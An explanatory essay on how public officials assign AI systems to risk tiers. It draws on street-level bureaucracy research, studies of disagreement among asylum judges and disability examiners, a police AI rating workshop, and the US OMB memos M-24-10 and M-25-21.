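# Frontline discretion and AI risk tiers in public agencies

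## Street-level bureaucracy and risk tiers: the background

A risk tier is a category in a government's AI policy that determines which safeguards a use of AI must have. Many governments now sort their own AI systems into tiers. US federal agencies have used an upper tier called high-impact AI since April 2025, Canadian departments assign levels through a scored questionnaire, and the European Union and California have their own schemes. Governments use tiers mostly to save resources. A large agency may run everything from spam filters to software that flags benefit fraud, and it does not have the staff to test all of it with equal care, so it reserves testing, impact assessments and appeal rights for the uses that could seriously harm people.

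The agency that wants a system often also chooses the system's tier, a practice called self-classification. The person who chooses is seldom an AI specialist. It may be a programme manager, technology officer, buyer or caseworker with a page of loosely worded criteria and a lot of other work. Scholars of public administration have written about people in roughly this position for more than forty years, under the heading of street-level bureaucracy. Their central observation is that officials who apply a vague rule have discretion, meaning they can choose among several permissible readings of the rule or courses of action, and that their choices add up to the policy the public actually gets.

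### How a tiered policy works

A typical tiered policy has four parts. The first defines the upper tier, usually by consequences. For example, a system might belong there if its output is a main ground for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or benefits. The second lists uses, such as hiring or benefit eligibility, that are presumed to belong in the upper tier unless an official determines otherwise. The third requires someone to apply the definition and the list to a particular system and record the result. The fourth sets the safeguards, which depend on that result.

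Two managers can apply the same policy without misreading it and still put the same tool in different tiers. In an invented example, a county benefits office buys a tool that reads a claimant's file (the application, doctors' letters, earlier decisions) and writes a half-page summary for the caseworker. The county's policy uses the definition above, and its list includes "determining eligibility for benefits." One manager puts the tool in the lower tier, reasoning that the caseworker determines eligibility and the tool only saves reading time. A manager in the next county, under the same policy, knows that caseworkers there close forty files a day and seldom open the original documents. That manager concludes that caseworkers in practice base their decisions on the summary, and puts the tool in the upper tier.

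Suppose the tool tends to leave out hospital letters that arrive as scans. Staff in the second county have a fair chance of noticing, because they have to compare summaries with full files before launch. Claimants there learn that software had a part in the decision and can ask a person to review it. The first county has no test, notice or review, so a claimant whose hospital letter went missing gets an ordinary refusal and has no reason to suspect software. Nobody is likely to revisit the tier either, because the officials who check safeguards work from the list of upper-tier systems, and this tool is not on it. Under-classification is therefore hard to notice, while over-classification, placing a system in a higher tier than the rule's purpose calls for, creates some weeks of paperwork that everyone involved can see and complain about.

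### From working conditions to policy

The term "street-level bureaucrat" comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, revised 2010). It refers to public employees, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with people and have wide discretion over what those people receive. Lipsky argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, if a legislature promises every claimant individual attention but caseworkers have five minutes for each, the policy in practice is five minutes per claimant.

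The argument starts from the conditions of the work. Time is chronically short. In one court that Lipsky describes, an observer saw 72 percent of cases disposed of in a minute or less. Adding staff does not end the shortage, because demand for a free service tends to grow until it uses up the new capacity. Goals are vague or conflicting, often because legislators who could not settle a dispute passed it down to administrators in loose language. It is also hard to measure whether a worker has done the job well. Under these conditions workers cannot treat every case on its merits, so they sort cases into types, handle the urgent ones and leave others unattended. More rules do not necessarily help. Welfare regulations, for example, can be so long and change so often that staff can only apply them selectively.

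Lipsky's most telling example for risk tiers is how schools classified pupils. Boston at one point had 4,000 pupils in classes for children it labelled retarded and only 70 whom it classified as emotionally disturbed, though specialists expected the two conditions to be about equally common. He attributed the gap to which special classes existed and which label school staff preferred. By the same logic, an office with no money for testing AI systems might find few that need it.

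The manager with the benefits tool shares several of these conditions: little time, a phrase like "significant effects" to interpret, and nobody who later points out that the tier was wrong. One would expect shortcuts here too. The manager might copy the tier of a similar system, accept the vendor's description, or assume that a human signing the decision settles the matter. If enough offices did the same, these habits would become the risk policy in practice, whatever the official text said.

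Lipsky's analysis does not fit purchasing managers perfectly, though. His definition includes regular contact with citizens, and a purchasing manager mostly meets vendors. Lipsky said explicitly that his analysis depends on the working conditions he lists and is less likely to apply without them. A caseworker faces a claimant who may plead, shout or produce the missing letter. The manager who sets a tier decides about thousands of people at once without meeting them, which probably leaves less room for favouritism but also much less chance of correcting mistakes.

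### The case for discretion and the case against

A familiar objection to discretion is that it lets unelected officials treat people arbitrarily, indulge their biases or take bribes. Even when officials use it honestly, discretion produces unequal treatment. In the invented example, two claimants with identical files get different protection because they live on opposite sides of a county line. Self-classification adds a conflict of interest, because the manager who picks the tier often also has to meet the launch deadline and pay for testing.

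The fullest defence of frontline discretion is *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), by the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On his first morning, his script was to greet people, check whether they had an appointment, and send those without one to the main desk. That afternoon, a case manager with a free slot told him to send over anyone without an appointment if he thought they needed to see someone. This made him a gatekeeper, and it is hard to see what list could have replaced his judgment. Zacka argues that officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once, that these demands conflict, and that no one can fix the right balance in advance without prejudging cases they have not seen. He grants that controls beforehand and penalties afterwards are necessary, but they only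 rule out improper actions, and officials still have to choose among the options that remain.

The second county manager is an example, since whoever drafted the list of presumed cases could not have known that caseworkers in that office never open the originals. But the defence applies only in part to tiers. Zacka would leave judgment with frontline staff because they are closest to the individual case. Someone who sets a tier decides on a whole class of cases before any of them has arisen, which is closer to writing a rule than to applying one. At that stage, local staff can contribute knowledge of how their office really works, and the argument for letting them decide depends on how good that knowledge is.

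### Managers and ambiguous rules

Lipsky describes a conflict between managers, who want results that match the agency's objectives, and workers, who want a manageable load and room to decide for themselves. Tony Evans, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, objects that this account "brackets off" managers' own discretion and presents them as faithfully passing on official policy, with no agenda of their own. Drawing on a study of two social work teams in an English social services department, he argues that senior managers interpret policy, set priorities and allocate money, which creates some of the confusion and shortages that frontline staff have to cope with. On this view, frontline staff sometimes use their discretion to fill gaps that senior managers left.

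The objection matters for AI because the people who assign tiers are often managers themselves. Evans distinguishes senior managers, who work close to politicians, from local managers, who often share a professional background with their staff and are hard to tell apart from them. The manager with the benefits tool is a local one. If the chief information officer has already indicated that summarising tools belong in the lower tier, the manager's signature only records the officer's decision. It may also protect the officer, since Evans notes that those higher up often use front-line experts as cover when an impractical plan goes wrong.

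*Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Matland, 1995) reviewed a field split between top-down and bottom-up accounts and proposed that whether the top or the bottom of the hierarchy prevails depends on how ambiguous a policy is and how much conflict surrounds it. When both are low, implementation is "administrative", and orders pass down the line with much the same results everywhere. When a policy is clear but contested, implementation is "political", and the more powerful side gets its way. When a policy is ambiguous but uncontested, implementation is "experimental", and results depend on who is involved locally and what resources they have. When ambiguity and conflict are both high, implementation is "symbolic", and the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome, according to the summary in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016).

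Tier criteria such as "significant effects" are ambiguous, so Matland's model suggests that their application will vary locally. The level of conflict probably differs from system to system. Few people will argue over a summarising tool, and its tier may depend on whether the office employs a privacy lawyer or a curious analyst. When the upper tier would delay a system that a police chief or an agency director badly wants, the tier may depend on who supports the purchase and who opposes it. The model also suggests a testable remedy. If drafters reduce the ambiguity with a closed list or a scored questionnaire, results should become more uniform across offices.

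### Do computers take the discretion away?

A rival view holds that the front line is the wrong place to look for discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies changed as they computerised. Officials who awarded student grants once knew their applicants and judged them freely. They gave women less on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s. Each step the agency automated forced it to standardise the step before, and by the early 1980s officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. Speeding fines changed in a similar way. From 1990 a camera picture could become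 a fine without anyone weighing the circumstances, and prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine on the grounds that a road sign had been missing.

They concluded that discretion had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. When these people define a vague term in code, they make a decision for everyone that a caseworker used to make for one person, so a mistake can also affect everyone. An administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance system. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the shift had gone further. By 2014 the computer was deciding 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications, and it settled some 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Data analysts had joined the designers, and staff mostly handled the cases that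 the system rejected or flagged.

Applied to AI risk, this would mean that designers, rather than managers, make the important decision. A designer who chooses whether the benefits summary ends with a recommendation to refuse arguably does more to determine how dangerous the tool is than the manager who assigns its risk tier.

Other researchers reply that discretion shifts rather than disappears. Zouridis and colleagues themselves cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff kept their freedom to interpret but that computer records concealed it. They also cite a study of inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their own freedom. Staff who enter data into a system can still influence its output, while managers or ministers formally have to approve each new application. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang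 (2025) describe a long debate between "curtailment", in which technology narrows officials' discretion, and "enablement", in which better information widens it. They find evidence for both, depending on the task, and argue that AI redistributes discretion across levels of an institution.

The difficulty of automating some laws is another reason to think that people will keep doing the classification step for some time. Bovens and Zouridis limited their thesis to large "decision-making factories" and noted that laws with an if/then structure are much easier to automate than laws that tell an official which interests to weigh. Unlike a speeding rule, a test of "significant effects" requires this kind of weighing. So even an agency that has replaced most of its caseworkers with software needs someone to decide what the tier definition means for that software.

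### Choosing the tier, choosing what to report, choosing how to use the output

Arguments about discretion and AI tend to run together three choices that different people make at different times.

Choosing the tier is the only one of these decisions that policies openly assign to somebody. Lipsky's account of American veterans' hospitals offers a close precedent. For years the hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for veterans awaiting admission, who were covered by an exception called "pre-bedcare". Doctors used it for many patients they apparently never meant to admit. Once the hospitals could offer outpatient care openly, the pre-bedcare list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, while the new programme took in 148, 51 of them by direct transfer. The doctors were acting for their patients, and a manager who misclassifies an AI system may also be sincere, believing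 that the safeguards are a waste of time for a useful tool.

Before anyone can pick a tier, someone has to notice that there is something to classify. Deciding whether a product counts as AI, or as a use that the office must report, is easy to overlook because it may not feel like a decision. A summarising feature can arrive in a routine update to software that the office already owns. Zacka observes that ethical questions "do not come with a label", and an official who sees only an update will never apply the criteria. Officials can also leave something unreported on purpose. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects by offering applicants only the three with the highest vacancy rates. Some project managers did not report their vacancies to the central office, and the rule, which depended on those reports, failed.

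Caseworkers decide how to use a tool's output after its risk tier is on file. In Valencia, as Goldsmith and Yang recount, civil servants treat alerts from a system that looks for irregularities in public purchasing as starting points, and they can override them. Staff elsewhere may follow a score without questioning it. These choices can undo the tier. The first county's manager put the benefits tool in the lower tier on the assumption that caseworkers would read the files, but caseworkers who are short of time may not.

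### What would count against the claim

Applied to AI risk, the street-level argument is that local staff, through their discretion, do more than legislators, senior officials or software designers to determine which systems get safeguards and how much those systems affect people. This is plausible, but the original theory was criticized as merely plausible. Hasenfeld, whom Evans quotes, objected in 1981 that there was no evidence that practice in welfare offices and schools owed more to the discretion of lower-level workers than to the deliberate policies of senior officials. He thought frontline discretion had a real effect, but a far more limited one than Lipsky implied.

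The AI version is open to the same objection, and several findings would weaken it. If records show that a department head or central office set the tier, or regularly overruled the local choice, then the decision belongs higher up. If tiers follow from what the vendor built or how the vendor described it, the decision belongs more to the designers. The tier might also make no practical difference, because offices skip the required safeguards or because caseworkers rely on the output equally in both tiers. Discretion over the tier would then matter little, though discretion over the use of the output might still matter a great deal.

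The most direct evidence that frontline discretion matters little would be non-specialists in different offices reading the same criteria and putting the same system in the same tier nearly every time. That would mean the wording determines the tier and it hardly matters who applies it. Disagreement is harder to establish than it looks. Two agencies can report very different shares of upper-tier systems because one buys riskier software, even if their staff would judge any given system the same way. A fair test has to give several people the same system and the same criteria, or assign cases to them at random.

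## How disagreement is measured: asylum judges, disability examiners and a police workshop

Two agencies with different software can report different shares of upper-tier systems even if they would classify every system the same way. Researchers call such differences in the cases being decided "case mix". Case mix makes raw rates hard to compare, including the very different shares of high-impact systems that US federal agencies report.

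To separate differences between officials from differences between their cases, researchers can study randomly assigned cases or give officials the same ones. Courts and benefit offices often assign cases almost at random, and two large American studies use this. Giving officials identical cases is harder to arrange, but researchers in Britain did so in a study of AI tools in policing, published in 2026.

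### Asylum claims in the same building

To win asylum in the United States, an applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. That test is about as open-ended as "significant effects", and the official must also decide whether the applicant is telling the truth. People who come forward on their own first see an asylum officer at one of eight regional offices. If the officer does not grant the claim, it usually goes to an immigration judge, who hears it from the start. Clerks assign cases to officers at random, and the courts assign cases to judges without considering the merits of each case.

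In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and about 140,000 by immigration judges. To control for differences in caseload, they kept only applicants from countries that produced many claims and had a grant rate of at least 30 percent before the officers or the judges. They compared each official only with colleagues in the same office or court, then repeated the comparison for one nationality at a time. They excluded judges at detention centres, whose cases were not randomly assigned. They counted officials as outliers if their grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below the local average. For an average of 30 percent, that means a rate below 15 or above 45 percent.

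Many judges failed even this tolerant standard. In Miami, where half the judges were outliers, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. In New York, two judges in the same suite of offices granted 5 percent and 96 percent of Albanian claims. In Los Angeles, one judge heard 117 Chinese applicants and granted 9 percent of the claims, while a colleague heard 118 and granted 81 percent. Chance differences in the cases assigned to each judge cannot plausibly explain so large a gap across that many cases.

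The asylum officers were more uneven as a group. One region had a single outlier among 64 officers, and another had 27 among 53. The outlier rule exaggerates this contrast because it allows officers to deviate by 50 percent of their region's average grant rate, which is a much wider band around the first region's 62 percent than around the second's 26 percent. But two regions with similar averages, 35 and 38 percent, also differed: 6 percent of officers were outliers in one and 35 percent in the other. A supervisor reviewed every officer's decision in all eight regions, so review alone evidently does not produce uniformity. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought that training and quality checks could well explain why some offices were consistent. Even in a region where only 3 of 42 officers were outliers on Chinese claims, officers' grant rates for Indian claims ran from 3 to 88 percent, perhaps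 because they disagreed about how much persecution there was in India or how much fraud there was in the claims.

Some of the study's other comparisons are weaker. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of the time in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando, but nobody assigns applicants to cities at random. Applicants with lawyers won 45.6 percent of the time and those without 16.3 percent, but lawyers may pick stronger cases. The gender comparison is stronger, because judges do not choose their cases. Female judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for other factors. Among asylum officers, though, men granted claims slightly more often than women.

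None of this shows which judges were wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that a judge with an unusually high rate might be the fair one in a harsh court. They recommended better training and more independent appeals, not enforced quotas. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whom the *Stanford Law Review* asked to assess the policy implications, cautioned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

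### What a gap in rates leaves out

Random assignment makes rates comparable, but a rate is still a poor guide to agreement. Take two judges who each approve half of their cases. They might approve the same half, or exactly opposite halves, or they might both be tossing coins. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out how much the rates do reveal. If two judges would approve shares p and q of the same pool of cases, the share on which they would disagree is

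- at least |p − q|, and
- at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

Disagreement is lowest when the more lenient judge would approve every case that the stricter judge approves, and highest when their approvals overlap as little as possible. For the two Miami judges, the limits are 83 and 93 percent, so their approval rates alone nearly determine how often they would disagree. Usually the range is much wider. Fischman tries the method on two US Supreme Court justices. Over ten terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. Based on those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases. Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their actual rate of disagreement can be measured, and it was 41 percent.

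Minimum estimates of disagreement can be far below the true level. *Judicial Errors*, a working paper on Canadian refugee appeals, uses the fact that some institutions decide cases in several stages to better estimate how different judges would treat the same appeal. It estimates that judges would disagree on at least 17 percent of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods, in a system that approved only 14 percent of appeals on average. It also finds that the quality of judges' decisions improved with experience and fell with workload, which fits Lipsky's account of how time pressure affects officials.

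Agreement also doesn't make decisions correct. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case in the same wrong way. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly increases inconsistency but lowers the error rate.

Recent American asylum figures show that consistency can rise for reasons that have little to do with better judgment. A later analysis by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, put the typical gap between judges at more than 56 percentage points, so that an applicant might have a 15 percent chance of asylum with one judge and a 71 percent chance with another (*Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*). The denial rate has since risen, from 50 percent in June 2024 to 94 percent in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026), which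 used TRAC's data. Two judges who each grant 6 percent of claims can disagree on at most 12 percent of them, however differently they judge the applicants. So large a fall in grants is also hard to attribute to the temperaments of individual judges. Some of it may reflect which judges remain, since the administration fired many of them (TRAC, 2026). But the grant rate was already falling under the previous president, and the trend showed no visible break when the administration changed, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025).

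The same arithmetic applies to AI tiers. An agency whose managers never put anything in the upper tier would be perfectly consistent.

### Disability examiners

American disability examiners resemble the managers who assign risk tiers more closely than judges do. They have no medical training, though they can consult a doctor or a psychologist, and they must decide whether a lasting impairment leaves someone unable to do substantial paid work. They get much more help than a page of tier criteria offers. Following fixed steps, they screen out minor or temporary impairments, admit people with certain severe conditions, and then decide whether everyone else could do their old job or some other job. For that last step, they have a grid that takes account of age, education and work experience.

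Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied whether benefits keep people out of work. They needed applicants who differed only in which examiner they happened to get. Managers at 12 state offices, which together handled 40 percent of claims in 2006, told them that a computer assigned nearly every new case to the next available examiner. The exceptions were mainly claims of terminal illness and, in some offices, particular kinds of impairment assigned to trainees. The researchers could identify both in the data and adjust for them. They then compared about 8,700 examiners across 2.2 million applications decided in 2005 and 2006.

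Examiners approved about a third of applicants at this first stage. Their individual approval rates had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points, which fell to 6 points after Maestas and colleagues adjusted for applicants' age, impairment, past earnings, location and month of decision. Comparing raw rates would therefore have overstated the spread by about two-thirds, even in a system that assigns cases in rotation. Some of the remaining 6 points is chance. An examiner with the average caseload of 250 cases would differ from his or her true rate by about 3 points through luck alone, and one with fewer cases would differ by more. But the main results barely changed when the researchers corrected for small caseloads.

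For 60 percent of applicants, at least one examiner in the same office would have made a different first decision. Three-quarters of the refused applicants who appealed eventually won, so after appeals and new applications the share whose final outcome depended on the first examiner fell to 23 percent.

Both percentages exaggerate the differences applicants typically faced, because they compare the strictest possible examiner with the most lenient. Most examiners were close to their office's average. If every applicant had gone to an average examiner, only about 2 percent would have had a different result. Leaving out the most extreme 1 percent of examiners at each end would cut the 23 percent to just under 11. However, the calculation also assumes that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one approves. *Judicial Errors* tested that assumption on Canadian refugee judges and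 rejected it. If it also fails for disability examiners, they disagreed about more cases than their approval rates suggest.

The appeals may be the part of this study that matters most for AI tiers. A refused applicant knows about the refusal and has 60 days to contest it, and many do. The claimant whose hospital letter went missing never learned of the tier, so disagreement over tiers is more likely to last. The study also gives reason to doubt that a more structured test will make officials decide alike. The five steps and the grid may well have narrowed the differences, but many remained.

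### Thirteen police tools, rated green, amber or red

Neither study concerns AI, and neither had two officials decide the same file. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day workshop that comes closer, because participants assigned uses of AI to risk tiers. Thirty people took part: 15 from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. They worked in six mixed groups in the morning and six new ones in the afternoon, and nobody shared a group with the same person twice. For each of 13 uses of AI, a group received a sheet with a real example, the tool's aims and its known risks. The group then chose green (low risk, deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote down its reasons. The organisers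 asked everyone to consider racial bias but gave them no other criteria.

The groups completed 76 worksheets but did not always choose a colour, which left 57 ratings. The table sorts the uses by how much the groups agreed. Five groups make ten possible pairs, four groups make six, and three groups make three.

| Use of AI | Ratings | Pairs of groups that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting officers | 5 amber | 10 of 10 |
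| Predicting who will reoffend | 4 red | 6 of 6 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3 amber | 3 of 3 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 amber | 3 of 3 |
| Reviewing body-worn camera footage for misconduct | 4 amber, 1 between green and amber | 6 of 10 |
| Analysing public sentiment, such as social media | 4 green, 1 amber | 6 of 10 |
| Summarising community feedback | 3 green, 2 amber | 4 of 10 |
| Public-facing virtual assistant | 3 green, 2 amber | 4 of 10 |
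| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 amber, 2 red | 4 of 10 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 amber, 3 red | 4 of 10 |
| Bias-auditing dashboards | 2 green, 2 amber | 2 of 6 |
| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 1 green, 2 amber | 1 of 3 |
| Transcribing and translating calls and interviews | 1 green, 3 amber, 1 red | 3 of 10 |

The agreement rate is the simplest summary:

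agreement rate = pairs that agree ÷ all pairs

Two groups that looked at the same tool chose the same colour 56 times out of 101, or 55 percent of the time.

That number flatters the groups, because some agreement would happen by accident. Suppose two managers each put 95 percent of systems in the lower tier and pick them blindly. They will agree on about 90 percent of systems without having exercised any judgment at all. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

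kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The chance figure for the workshop is the sum of the squares of each colour's share of all 57 ratings. There were 32 ambers, 14 greens, 10 reds and 1 in between, which gives 0.315 + 0.060 + 0.031 + 0.000, or about 0.41. Kappa is (0.55 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41), which comes to 0.25 when calculated from the unrounded figures. If each of the 13 uses counts equally, instead of each pair, the result is 0.32.

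The groups agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. Without the one use that every group rated red, kappa drops from 0.25 to 0.14. Jorgensen and colleagues also report recruitment inconsistently, with four groups rating it in their text and five in their table. Using four would make kappa 0.23.

Kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, but most of these were mild. Only one of the 45 pairs that disagreed was split between green and red. Real tier policies often have just two levels, which is a reason to merge amber and red into a single upper tier. Merging them raises agreement to 74 percent, but it also raises chance agreement to 63 percent, so kappa is still only 0.31. Researchers have also used kappa to measure agreement among people who read the EU AI Act and classify systems under it.

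Agreement also depends on case mix, meaning which cases the raters see. Officials would nearly all agree about a spam filter, so an inventory full of spam filters would show high agreement. The 13 uses in the workshop included several well-known controversies, so the groups probably agreed less often than they would have on an ordinary police force's full list of software.

### Why the groups differed

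The written reasons suggest that groups often disagreed because they pictured different systems under the same name. Transcription is the clearest case. The group that chose green focused on compliance with existing rules, data security and officer training. The group that chose red worried that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that this would harm Black people most. Across the groups, people were more comfortable with transcripts that would never serve as evidence than with transcripts of emergency calls or for use in court, but the word "transcription" covers all of these. A form that asked how the transcript would be used might have removed some of the disagreement.

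A second source of disagreement was whether the software would help an officer decide or decide for the officer, much as in the invented example of the benefits office. The more accepting groups saw software that advises whether to pursue an investigation as one aid among several, though they too feared that officers would rely on it too much. The groups that chose red found the idea unethical and worried about bias and about people gaming the system. No tier definition can resolve this, because the answer depends on how officers will use the advice when they are busy.

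Unanimous ratings could also hide important conditions. Every group that rated live facial recognition chose amber, but they attached conditions, such as using it only for serious crime and checking whom the police put on the watchlist. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology when a study it had commissioned found that it performed significantly differently for Black people. The amber rating had not changed, but anyone relying on it would have needed to notice that one of the conditions was now in doubt.

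By contrast, the groups objected to the very idea of predicting reoffending. They doubted that predicting a person's rearrest would prevent any crime, and suggested asking instead what would help that person not to reoffend. The paper's summary that participants rejected three uses "outright" is a little strong, because some groups would have allowed the other two, victim prediction and advice on investigations, although both had average ratings above amber.

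### What the workshop can and cannot support

Each rating came from a group, and a group that settled on amber may have included people who wanted green and people who wanted red. Similarly, Fischman (2007) modelled American appeal panels that decided asylum and sex discrimination cases, and estimated that the rate of open dissent substantially understates how often the judges disagree, because dissenting has drawbacks for a judge. Thirty people rating alone might well have shown a lower kappa than the six groups did. But group members could correct one another's misreadings, so it is not certain that the kappa would have been lower.

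All the groups rated the uses in the same order, so tiredness or an early argument could have affected the later ratings. The organisers found most participants through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to address the disparities that Black people face in policing. Many already knew the subject well and were willing to work with the police. They were not the managers who would approve a purchase. They had no deadline, budget or vendor to deal with, and their choices had no consequences. Fischman raises a similar worry about surveys that ask judges to decide written scenarios, since real cases involve advocates and consequences. An agency manager would have more reason to choose green than the participants did, and the workshop cannot measure how much more.

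The discussion did add knowledge that no single rater is likely to have. In the session on body-worn cameras, participants pointed out that cameras are sometimes off and that officers may choose when to record, so software that searches the footage for misconduct would miss some of what matters. When discussing tools that predict victims, they warned that people tend to see Black women as less vulnerable and that the training data would reflect this. An official would have had trouble finding either point in a vendor's description. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the groups kept returning to whether a tool works, whether it brings a real benefit, and whether everyone would share in that benefit, although the instructions mentioned only racial bias.

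Some community representatives held back at first because they lacked technical knowledge. Many of the police officers had no more technical knowledge but spoke up anyway. An agency that simply adds an outsider to its classification meeting may therefore hear less than it expects.

It is still unclear whether deliberation makes tiers more consistent, because nobody recorded what each participant would have chosen before the discussion. Jorgensen and colleagues note that their mixed groups accepted more uses of AI than police professionals did in an earlier study in Scotland, which hints that the choice of participants affects the tier. But the participants in the two studies also answered different questions, so the comparison has the same weakness as any other comparison of raw rates.

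## Federal agencies and the high-impact label

US federal agencies classify their own AI under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies carry out the president's policies. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB issued it on April 3, 2025 to replace a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. M-25-21 has a single upper tier, high-impact AI. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses that marks which are high-impact, so outsiders can see the results of thousands of tier decisions, but seldom the reasons for them.

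### The definition, the list and who may depart from it

OMB counts AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets.

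Most arguments are about the term "principal basis", which OMB does not define. In the main text of its memo, OMB says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an official's signature does not by itself keep a tool out of the upper tier. But in a footnote, OMB says AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, because its output may not actually serve as a principal basis. Both managers in the invented benefits example could therefore defend their choice. The first could cite the footnote, and the second could answer that caseworkers who never open the file have no other basis for a decision.

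OMB then lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding on federal benefits and loans, detecting fraud against government services, and hiring federal staff. A use outside the list can still meet the definition.

An agency can rebut the presumption that an AI use is high-impact if "an appropriate agency official" notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve this decision first, but can reverse it at any time and must show it to OMB on request. OMB also directs agency heads to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess and accept the risks of an AI use, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable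 for its results. These officials know the work well, but they have a conflict of interest when they classify their own AI uses.

If a use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not develop the system and a signature from the person who accepts the risk
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
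- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice, but only after a written risk assessment of the specific system finds that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that decision.

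Agencies can remove the high-impact label more easily than they can waive a single safeguard. A waiver requires a risk assessment and a personal decision by the Chief AI Officer, while a less senior official can avoid all seven required practices by documenting that the use is not high-impact. The record fits this incentive. Agencies reported rebutting the presumption that a use was high-impact 110 times for 2025, but waivers were rare when FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, checked in April 2026, although Homeland Security had described a detailed procedure for granting them.

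### How the earlier labels worked

The Biden administration's OMB set out its rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. It required extra safeguards for AI uses with either of two labels, rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
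| Test in the definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects (for safety, also AI that acts directly) | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects |
| When the presumption applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of a listed activity | AI is a principal basis for a decision or action in a listed category |
| Who can rebut it | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official" |
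| What the rebuttal needs | A documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written notice to the Chief AI Officer |
| When OMB hears of it | Within 30 days | On request |

The last row is a little simplified. A summary table at the end of M-25-21 lists these determinations among what agencies report to OMB every year, which does not quite match the main text.

Two widely used accounts describe the test in the 2024 memo differently, and each is partly right. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a change from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to uses that are "the principal basis" for them. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* says both administrations' definitions use "a principal basis". The definitions did use "principal basis" in both years, but the 2024 memo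 introduced its lists of presumed uses with the broader "control or significantly influence", which OMB replaced in 2025.

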